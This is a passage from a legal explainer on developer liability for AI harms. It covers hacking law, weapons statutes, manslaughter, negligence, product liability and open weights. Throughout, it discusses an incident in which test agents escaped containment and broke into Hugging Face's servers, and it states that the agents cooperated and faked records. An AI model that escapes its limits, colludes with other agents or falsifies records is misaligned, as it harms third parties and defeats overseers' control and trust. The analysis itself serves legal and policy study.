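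Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on July 31 that the company would not take legal action at that time. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking statute and its unfair competition law, and OpenAI is contesting the suit. A violation of the state hacking statute may be easier to prove, because several of its offences require the defendant to act "knowingly" rather than intentionally, and one covers a person who causes someone else's computer "to be accessed". The plaintiff would still have to show that OpenAI knew enough about what its agents were doing.

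### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on October 1, 2026 that would relax the intent requirement for AI agents. It had not become law by early December. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill sets separate standards for the company or person that operates an agent and for the developer that made it.

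The hacking statute would cover an operator that knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking. This would close the gap in Ballard Spahr's argument. The prosecutor would have to show that the operator meant to run the agent, which is rarely in doubt, but not that it meant to enter the victim's computer. MeriTalk's wording attaches the recklessness to the agent, which is odd because an agent has no mental state in law. Hawley's own description is clearer. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he would hold users liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way".

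A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This would cover a developer that sells an agent to a customer who then deploys it. Under present law, that developer has not itself accessed any computer, and the victim cannot use the federal Act to sue over careless design.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, and it knew its models could hack because it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. Its filters were off for an accepted reason, so the answer would probably depend on how it had isolated the test and how it responded to the warnings in May and June. The bill could not make the July attack a crime, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

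The most debatable words are "had reason to know", because they would allow a conviction for something close to negligence. Murphy has said that executives could face prison. The offence Hawley described in September is narrower and would apply when companies know that their agents are capable of crime. But a rule based only on actual knowledge would give developers a reason not to test their models. Developers of open-weight models would have particular difficulty, since users can remove the safeguards.

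Bailey is not sure that a new statute would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. The bill could partly address this objection by covering any autonomous program, but it would then also affect people who run ordinary security scanners. The attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. Such a suit may be more useful than prosecution if a company is still running a dangerous test.

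### The UK Computer Misuse Act

British law would probably give the same result for an accidental escape. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so Morris would have been guilty in Britain as well. Section 3 covers a person who is reckless about impairing a computer, but only if that person knows that the act is unauthorised. As under the American statute, recklessness about damage is not enough on its own.

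It may be harder to convict a company in Britain, because English courts have traditionally looked for a guilty mind among its most senior people, though Parliament has been widening that rule since 2023. But the British Act is broader in one respect, because section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking, even if the supplier never accesses a victim's computer. A developer that published the weights of a strong hacking model, believing that criminals would probably use it, might risk prosecution under that section before any break-in occurred.

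## Could releasing a model that helps build weapons be a crime?

Under US federal law as of early December 2026, a developer that releases a model is probably not guilty of a crime if a stranger uses the model to build a weapon. The main weapons and terrorism statutes require that the developer intended the crime or knew it was helping a particular person or group commit one. Knowing that some unidentified user might commit a crime is not enough. State manslaughter laws require only recklessness or gross negligence, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer, as well as the attacker, caused the death.

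The state can prosecute a person who uses a model to build a weapon, but not an AI agent that breaks into a server on its own. The developer's guilt depends on what it knew about the weapon-builder.

### What the weapons statutes require

| Offence (title 18) | Conduct | Mental state | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 842(p)(2)(A) | Distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence | 20 years |
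| 842(p)(2)(B) | Giving a person such information | Knowledge that this person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence | 20 years |
| 175(a) | Making or possessing a biological weapon, or assisting a foreign state or organisation to do so | Knowledge | Life |
| 229 | Making, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or assisting anyone to do so | Knowledge | Any term of years; life or the death penalty if someone dies |
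| 2339A | Providing material support for listed terrorism-related crimes | Knowledge or intent that the support will be used for one | 15 years; life if someone dies |
| 2339B | Providing material support to a designated foreign terrorist organisation | Knowledge of the support, and of the group's designation or terrorism | 20 years; life if someone dies |

Section 842(p) comes closest to describing what a dangerous model does. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces it to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, when a recipe for a similar bomb appeared online within hours. The version the Senate passed that year covered anyone who knew the information would be used for a federal crime. The Justice Department recommended requiring knowledge of what "a particular recipient" intends, and Congress followed that advice in 1999. A developer that offers weights to millions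 of people may be almost certain that one of them is dangerous. That might have met the knowledge requirement in the 1995 version, but it does not meet the one Congress enacted.

It is also unclear whether weights are "information pertaining to" making a weapon, since they yield instructions only when someone runs the model. Courts are supposed to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, which would help the developer.

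The biological weapons offence, section 175 in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers anyone who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization", but it does not mention assisting an individual. If the weapon-builder works alone, a prosecutor would have to use the general law on accomplices. The chemical weapons offence does cover assisting an individual.

"Material support" includes training, expert advice and intangible property, so access to a model could qualify. Section 2339B is the greater danger for a company that sells access because it does not require knowledge of a planned attack. If the company learned that a customer was a designated terrorist group and kept serving it, the company could be guilty even if the group used the model only for translation. A developer that publishes weights has not dealt with the group, even though the group's members can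 download them like anyone else. That matters because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court distinguished services performed in coordination with a terrorist group from independent activity.

### Why knowing that some users are criminals is not enough

A person who aids and abets a federal crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. The accomplice must do something to help and must intend the crime to succeed. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone has the necessary intent if they actively take part in a crime knowing its full extent in advance.

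Most developers are in the position of a shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives, at least until they learn that a particular user intends harm. The shopkeeper knows that a few buyers will stab somebody, but the sales are lawful. If a customer says he is going to stab his neighbour and the shopkeeper hands him a knife anyway, a jury could find that the shopkeeper meant to help.

Three recent Supreme Court decisions support this distinction. All three were civil cases, so none involved a prosecution.

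In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a victim of an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no special connection to the attack.

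In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico argued that American gun makers knew some dealers were supplying drug cartels and kept selling through them. The Court was again unanimous, finding that the complaint described indifference to trafficking rather than participation in it. This decision is the most useful to AI developers facing prosecution because the Court had to apply the criminal aiding-and-abetting statute, even though the suit was for damages.

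*Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026, concerned an internet provider whose customers pirated music. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement "only if it intended" them to use the service that way. The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains that continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. The result was unanimous, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued separately that other forms of secondary liability should remain available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). The case interprets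 copyright rules, so it is only a loose guide to criminal law. Still, a model trained specifically to design weapons and advertised to extremists would look much more like a tailored service than a general-purpose model does.

One passage in *Taamneh* helps prosecutors, because it leaves open the possibility that some goods are so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group could amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. The Court cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company was convicted of conspiracy after supplying a doctor with far more morphine than a legitimate practice could need. A model that can help make a pathogen is arguably more like morphine than like a social network. But the drug company could tell from the doctor's orders that he was misusing the drug, while a developer that publishes weights may never learn who downloaded them.

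### A developer publishes the weights despite its own test

Suppose a developer's tests show that its model helps novices make a pathogen, and the developer publishes the weights anyway, hoping to attract researchers and customers. Someone the company has never heard of downloads them, makes the pathogen and kills several people.

Under section 842(p), the prosecutor would have to prove that the company wanted someone to commit a violent crime or knew that this man planned one. The test report proves neither. Under section 175, the prosecutor would have to show that the company knowingly assisted an organisation, but the man acted alone. The chemical weapons statute does not apply to a pathogen, and even if the weapon had been chemical, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the company knew it was helping someone make one. Section 2339A applies only if the company knew or intended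 that the model would be used for a listed crime, and section 2339B applies only to support for a terrorist organisation. An aiding-and-abetting charge would fail because the company did not intend the attack.

The report would still matter, because the company could no longer claim that it had no idea the model was dangerous. The dispute would instead be about what the company knew of its users. A prosecutor might argue that publishing the weights was a way of avoiding that knowledge, and so was wilful blindness. But that doctrine generally requires a person to suspect a specific fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. Publishing a model openly for ordinary commercial reasons probably does not qualify.

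The report could also help the defence if it showed that the model added little to what people could already do with other open models, or that the company had tried to remove the dangerous knowledge and believed it had succeeded.

Internal messages could matter more than the test. If an employee had written that the release would help a particular militant group and that this was good, the message would give the prosecutor evidence of intent and weaken the free-speech defence. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a civil case, a federal appeals court refused First Amendment protection to the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the publisher had conceded that it intended to assist criminals, but few AI developers would make a similar concession.

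Offering the same model as a service is safer because the company can cut off dangerous customers. It also carries more legal risk in some ways, because the company can see users' conversations, and this can produce the evidence needed to convict the company. If a user describes a planned attack, and an employee reads the conversation and lets the model keep helping, section 842(p)(2)(B) could apply. An automated warning that no one opened would be weaker evidence that the company knew about the plan, since a company's knowledge normally has to come from its staff.

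### Manslaughter and reckless endangerment

The test report is most damaging under state laws that punish recklessness. In New York, a person who recklessly causes a death commits second-degree manslaughter and faces up to 15 years in prison. In California, involuntary manslaughter can be based on criminal negligence, meaning carelessness so extreme that it shows disregard for human life. A company that read a warning about mass casualties and released the model without acting on it might meet either standard.

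The risk must also be unjustifiable, so a jury would weigh the benefits of the release, the safeguards and the availability of similar models. The decision might be close for a model that was excellent at medicine and moderately helpful with pathogens. The risk would be much harder to justify if the company's safety staff had recommended against publication and managers had overruled them to beat a competitor by a week.

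Causation may be harder to prove. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame one person for a death when another person freely chose to kill, but they make exceptions when the killing was foreseeable. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son killed four students with a gun his father had bought him. The parents had a legal duty to control their son and had received specific warnings about him. A developer has no such relationship with a stranger who misuses its model and no such warnings about that person, though it may have foreseen the general type of attack more clearly than the Crumbleys did.

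Reckless endangerment avoids part of this problem because it does not require a death. In New York, it is a misdemeanour to recklessly create a substantial risk of serious physical injury, and a felony to recklessly create a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to human life. A prosecutor could in theory bring the charge as soon as a company published the weights, but would still have to prove that the release created a substantial risk to other people, perhaps with little evidence beyond laboratory tests. California, where several leading developers are based, has no general offence of this kind. The federal manslaughter statute would rarely apply, since it mainly covers federal land and similar places.

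### Could executives go to prison?

A company can be convicted of manslaughter but not imprisoned. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire, and paid a fine of about $3.5 million. No executive went to prison. A fine of that size would be trivial for a large AI developer, so the risk of executives being prosecuted personally may be a stronger deterrent.

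To convict an executive, the prosecutor would need to show what that person knew and did, not just that the company was guilty. A chief executive who read the pathogen report and approved the release could be charged with a recklessness offence, while one who never saw it would have a much better defence. This could discourage senior people from reading safety reports. The board committees promised in the White House's September accord would make ignorance harder to claim, because they are supposed to receive reports on such dangers.

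One exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which allows executives to be convicted of misdemeanours under federal food and drug law even if they didn't know about the violation. No federal statute applies the doctrine to the release of an AI model, but an article on Mondaq suggests that legislatures could extend it to AI agents. The article also notes that courts have found constitutional limits on imprisoning people for acts they neither directed nor knew about, and generally require some personal blameworthiness.

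### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The best-known criminal investigation of an AI company over a user's violence concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced the investigation on April 21, 2026, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start in October.

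In *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*, Gold (2026) reports that Uthmeier said ChatGPT had advised Ikner on weapons and on when and where to find more people. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available elsewhere on the internet and had not encouraged violence. It also said that after the shooting it had given police the account believed to be Ikner's.

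Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, and Uthmeier says ChatGPT would face a murder charge if it were a person. Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors need to find a human who had the mental state the offence requires. Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the defendant consciously intended the crime to take place. OpenAI's account does not suggest that any employee knew of the plan beforehand or wanted it to succeed.

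The investigation may be aimed at a theory other than aiding and abetting. Uthmeier said his office would examine "who knew what, designed what or should have known what", and its subpoena asked for organisation charts and lists of employees as well as policies on threats. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, which fits poorly with aiding and abetting but somewhat better with manslaughter by culpable negligence. In Florida, that charge requires a reckless disregard for life, and prosecutors would still have to prove causation. Uthmeier called the possible criminality of a language model "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

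WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) mentioned the criminal inquiry again on September 29, in a report on the state's separate civil case. No charges against OpenAI had become public by early December. (Arizona's criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies, announced in November, is about AI agents that apparently entered banks, not about a user's violence.)

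Other prosecutors have asked for changes without threatening charges. Twenty-one state and local prosecutors wrote to AI companies on December 3 about chatbots and gun violence, according to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*. They asked for voluntary safeguards, including human review of high-risk conversations about firearms and referral of serious threats to the police or mental health teams. A company that reviewed these conversations but did not refer serious threats could worsen its legal position, because its staff would know which users were dangerous.

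### Should reckless release be a crime?

In the pathogen example, the federal statutes don't cover the developer because they require more knowledge than it had, and state manslaughter laws apply only after someone has died. A new offence could fill this gap by covering a developer that recklessly creates a risk of mass casualties by releasing a model. A 2024 report that the State Department commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI went further and suggested considering a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences.

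The case for making the release of such a model a crime even if nobody dies is strongest for open weights, because nobody can recall them. Criminal law already punishes drunk drivers even if they hit nobody. The threat of damages also may not make a company careful enough when a catastrophe could cause more harm than its assets would cover.

Uthmeier's proposal in Florida would allow criminal penalties for any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that is involved in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The sanctions include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that his office had not released the full text when he announced the proposal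 on September 8. The legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027.

If the text does not require fault, it would impose strict criminal liability. A company could be convicted even if it had tested its model thoroughly, added sensible safeguards and blocked every suspicious user it found. That seems unfair, particularly because several companies may have handled the model before the crime, including the developer, a firm that modified it and a site that hosted it. "Distributes" could cover the hosting site even if it had no part in training the model. Since no developer can yet guarantee how a model will behave, the only sure way to comply would be to release nothing. Strict liability is easier to defend when it leads to compensation, because somebody has to bear the loss.

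An offence of recklessness largely avoids that objection, since it would punish only those who knew of the danger. Its main weakness is that it would give developers a reason not to test their models, as would a hacking offence based on actual knowledge. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring tests before release and punishing a grossly negligent failure to run them. It could also give a defence to a company that reported the results and followed the government's advice.

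A dangerous release would also be hard to define. Whether a model gives "substantial help" with a weapon depends on who receives the help and what other models can already do, and this may change within months as other developers release theirs. People are entitled to know in advance what conduct is criminal, so a workable statute would probably need a measurable threshold that an expert agency could update, with each update applying only to models released after it. The statute would do little about a foreign developer that released a model with the same capability and was beyond the reach of American prosecutors.

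## When must a developer pay for harm that its AI causes or enables?

As of early December 2026, negligence is the only clear basis in US law for making a developer pay for harm from its AI. The victim must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Victims who suffered an injury or property damage have the best chance. A victim that lost only money may recover nothing, even from a careless developer, and Hugging Face's losses were mostly of this kind. Some courts may treat AI systems as products, which would make certain claims easier. Some scholars want developers to pay no matter how careful they were. The European Union's new rules on defective software are more generous to injured individuals, but they cover only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

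The Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new safety rules makes these questions more important. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI czar David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new regulation. But there are few precedents on who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. State judges have made most of the relevant law, known as tort law, so the answers may also differ between states.

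### Proving negligence

A person suing for negligence must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

A duty of care is rarely hard to establish when an AI system injures someone or damages property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that a company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably exposes to such harm, including strangers. The paper, published two years before the Hugging Face attack, describes a hypothetical company that asks its model to write a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The paper says the company could plausibly be liable.

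To show a breach, the plaintiff must identify something the company should have done differently. A well-known test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) compares the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Skipping the precaution is careless if B < P × L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI could have paused its tests and rebuilt the containment for $2 million. If its staff should have seen a 10% chance of a $50 million break-in, the expected loss was $5 million, which is more than the cost of the precaution, so carrying on was careless. Carrying on would not have been careless if the chance was only 1%, because the expected loss was then $500,000. The warnings that staff received in May and June matter because they raise the probability that staff should have assigned to a break-in.

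In practice, courts often ask narrower questions than the formula suggests. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, writes in *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) that when a driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the model. A plaintiff would then struggle if the developer had used those techniques and they were not good enough. Hugging Face would have less trouble, because keeping a hacking test off the internet and fixing a known leak are ordinary precautions.

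Causation is also fairly easy to prove in that case, since OpenAI has traced the attack to its own agents. Most victims will know much less. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model.

A criminal's free choice, which lawyers call an intervening cause, is also an obstacle to liability in civil cases, but courts now tend to excuse a defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers regularly warn about misuse of their own models, so they will find it hard to argue that they couldn't foresee it. But courts can apply foreseeability flexibly. Some have protected gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings because they thought such liability undesirable, and courts could do the same for AI developers.

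A developer might also argue that nobody could have predicted how its agent would cause harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a novel or obscure route to harm should not excuse the developer. This fits the ordinary rule that the general type of harm must be foreseeable but the exact mechanism need not be. OpenAI may not have expected its agents to turn a package store into a message board, but a break-in is a foreseeable result of losing control of agents built to hack. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) calls the assumption that AI is too unpredictable for existing liability rules "technological exceptionalism." A California statute in force since January 2026 rejects one version of that argument by preventing defendants from claiming that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute foreseeability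 and causation.

Hugging Face's hardest problem would be that its known costs, mostly for investigation and repairs, may count as purely financial loss. Negligence law generally does not compensate a stranger for such loss, because one mistake can cost an enormous number of people money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for instance, the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its servers, but courts disagree about whether interference with data or software is property damage.

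Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, calls gaps like this the "remedial black-hole problem". One of his examples is a negligently built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human who did this would be liable for fraud, but the AI is not a legal person and its developer ordinarily has no duty to prevent purely financial loss, so nobody has to compensate the customer. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), he proposes that developers should owe a duty of care to prevent their agents from doing things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Breaking into a company's servers is such an act, so Hugging Face would probably have a claim under his rule even if its loss was purely financial, though it would still have to show that OpenAI was careless.

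He would make that easier too, by letting a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, without expert evidence about the company's methods. Courts already allow similar inferences, such as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. This would help a small victim more than Hugging Face, which already has OpenAI's technical report and two outside studies.

### A developer's tests and promises as evidence

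Plaintiffs will usually start with the developer's own documents. A company whose test showed that its model could help make a pathogen cannot easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The test result does not prove carelessness, because the company may have dealt with the danger properly. But the result becomes damaging if the company released the model with safeguards that its staff had already bypassed.

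A published safety framework gives the plaintiff a list of precautions that the company considered reasonable. If the company promised in its framework not to resume any test after an escape until someone had found the cause, and staff resumed one anyway, a jury could treat the broken promise as evidence of negligence. Courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard, partly because doing so would penalise companies for setting themselves higher standards than the law requires.

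Violating a safety statute usually counts for more if the legislature passed it to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A violation of California's SB 53 might therefore help the victims of a catastrophe, but it would help Hugging Face less, because the Act is about catastrophic risk.

A developer that follows industry practice can still be found negligent, though failing to follow it is strong evidence of negligence. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not having a working radio aboard, even though most tugs had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry some legal weight. OpenAI can say that developers normally turn off a model's filters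 to measure its hacking ability, but a plaintiff could accept that and still argue that such a test needs much better containment than OpenAI had.

Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove carelessness, because companies might otherwise delay the repairs. OpenAI's later improvements to its test environments would therefore be of limited use to Hugging Face. But OpenAI's public concession that some early signals could have prompted a faster response is probably admissible.

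All this gives companies a reason to look less hard for risks and write less down. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst features of relying on tort law, because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He concludes that the government or neutral experts must check that developers investigate those risks properly.

### Is a model a product?

Product liability can help someone who was hurt by a bad design but cannot show exactly how the company was careless. In many states, a plaintiff who alleges a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is similar to proving negligence. In California, by contrast, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

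A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the manufacturer should have disclosed. It generally works better for users than for third parties. For example, no warning to ChatGPT's customers would have protected Hugging Face.

These rules apply only to products, and courts have often regarded software as a service. The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with a chatbot for months, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product because her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

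That was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Later in 2026, Ramakrishnan wrote that no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

Courts may answer the question in other suits. The complaint in *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. This case is closer than *Garcia* to those that worry governments, because the victim was not the user. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), she sued the chatbot's developer and not the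 people who typed the prompts, and her claims include defective design and failure to warn.

Even a definite ruling that AI models are products would probably not help Hugging Face. Product liability usually requires a sale or some other commercial distribution, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. Ramakrishnan points out that, for the same reason, product liability will often fail to cover harm from stolen weights and from many open-source releases. It also generally excludes purely financial loss.

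### Should a careful developer have to pay?

People who blast rock with dynamite must pay for the damage they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule, called strict liability, to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone is careful.

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. Nobody yet knows how to make powerful models reliably safe, so a developer can follow best practice and still create a large risk. Negligence law leaves that risk with strangers, while strict liability shifts it to the developer, who then has a reason to find better precautions or to delay a release if none are good enough. Weil adds that regulators do not have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because companies pay more only if AI turns out to cause more harm.

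Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, considered the Hugging Face break-in a perfect example. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) notes that strict liability would spare a jury from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a fast-changing field. He concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not stolen data or financial loss. Hugging Face would therefore meet much the same obstacle as in a negligence claim. Courts are also reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

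A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, would impose strict liability on frontier developers, but only for catastrophic harm. It would cover the pathogen example if many people died, but it would not cover Hugging Face.

Ramakrishnan objects mainly that a developer does not receive all the benefits of its model. A model that finds security flaws protects millions of people who never pay for it. If the developer has to compensate every victim of misuse but earns only a fraction of the benefit, it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Weil expects companies and their customers to keep paying for AI whose benefits exceed its risks. That is convincing when the customers are the ones who benefit, but less so for defensive tools and open models, which largely benefit people who pay nothing.

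One advantage of strict liability is that a company loses less by discovering a danger through testing, because the test result doesn't decide whether it is liable. The result could still help a plaintiff prove causation or claim extra damages.

### Harm too large to pay for

Neither negligence nor strict liability gives a company much reason to worry about causing harm far greater than it can pay for. If a developer has $10 billion in assets and insurance, it loses the same $10 billion whether it causes $20 billion of harm or $2 trillion.

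Weil would therefore have courts add punitive damages for the risk a developer took in near misses, where its AI system causes a small harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that manipulates patients into joining a dangerous drug trial. The patients' injuries may be modest, but the incident would show that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more cunning system might have waited for a bigger opportunity.

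The calculation depends on how often near misses happen. If there are n near misses for every catastrophe of size L, the company should pay about L/n after each near miss. It can pay at most M, its assets plus its insurance, so the method works for catastrophes up to n × M. If M is $10 billion, the method could in principle account for $10 trillion of harm with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $100 billion with 10. Weil accepts that a government might need to approve models in advance if near misses turned out to be rare.

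Loss of control does not look rare, at least in testing. California alleges more than 80 cases at OpenAI. But nobody knows how many of them, if any, came close to a catastrophe, and a court would have to estimate that number.

Under Weil's approach, OpenAI would pay Hugging Face's losses and probably much more. Its agents escaped, cooperated and faked records, and he wants to punish that sort of behaviour before it becomes more dangerous. Current law would limit the extra payment. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which can include conscious disregard for other people's safety. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution rarely permits punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If Hugging Face proved $5 million in losses, punitive damages would usually have to stay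 below $50 million. Under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case. The limits in these two cases are constitutional, so Congress could not remove them through ordinary legislation.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it might demand better tests or charge a reckless company more. But since January 2026, standard policy wording has let American insurers exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. California law also prevents insurers from paying punitive damages on a company's behalf.

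Another model comes from nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to contribute to an insurance pool, provides relatively quick payment to victims, and caps the industry's liability. Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI developers might accept strict safety standards in return for a similar cap. Weil rejects the comparison because a cap protects the company from the losses he wants it to worry about. Nuclear operators also work under detailed safety rules, while frontier developers mostly do not, so a cap without such rules would be a bad deal for the public.

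### A criminal strips the safeguards from an open model

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking. A criminal downloads them, trains the safeguards away in an afternoon, and uses the model to take over the controls of several factories. The attack ruins the machinery, at a cost of $100 million, and the criminal has no money to pay for it.

The factories' loss includes property damage, so they avoid Hugging Face's main problem. The misuse was also foreseeable, since it is well known in the industry that users can remove safeguards from open weights. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), on product liability, would keep the developer responsible unless someone altered the AI model both substantially and unforeseeably. Removing its safeguards would probably count as foreseeable, so the developer would remain responsible.

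Causation would be harder to prove. The criminal ran the model on his own computer, so the developer has no record of what he did, and the factories may be unable to prove which model he used. If investigators seize the computer and find the developer's model on it, the developer will argue that he could have done the same with another open model. This argument gets weaker the more the developer's model outperformed other open models when it was released.

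The parties would dispute whether the decision to publish was a breach. The developer could do nothing more once the weights were out, so the factories have to argue that it should have tested the model with the safeguards removed, taken out the dangerous knowledge, or offered the model only as a service. Weil's concern about narrow inquiries applies here, because a court may prefer to ask whether the company ran the usual tests rather than whether it should have published at all. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic and thinks negligence can cover careless open-source releases. Strict liability may be less useful because, as Van der Merwe and colleagues note, courts usually stop applying it to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's control.

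If the factories win, the amount they receive depends on state law and the developer's finances. California lets a victim collect all of its economic losses from any one responsible party, so the developer could owe the full $100 million even if the criminal was mostly to blame. In a state that divides liability strictly by fault, a developer that was 20% responsible would owe $20 million. Meta could pay either sum. A start-up with $15 million in assets and a $10 million insurance policy could pay at most $25 million, so if it owed $100 million, the factories would bear the rest.

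A monitored service would have made the harm less likely but, as with criminal liability, would also have produced evidence against the company. A plaintiff could use its logs to identify the model, and an ignored alert would help prove carelessness. A company that publishes weights receives no such alerts. If courts looked only at what a company did after release, they would reward developers for giving up control, so they should also judge the decision to give up control.

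Often more companies are involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model and runs it in a cloud provider's data centre, and the agent harms someone else. Contracts can divide the cost between those companies. Dickinson Wright's article on AI agents, discussed earlier, reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause does not bind anyone who didn't sign it, so the factories could still sue the provider, which might then try to recover the money from its customer.

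Some consequences of an open release are too indirect for any lawsuit. Weil argues that a developer that publishes a strong model can push its rivals to rush out their own. If a rival's model then hurts somebody, the victim cannot realistically sue the first developer.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

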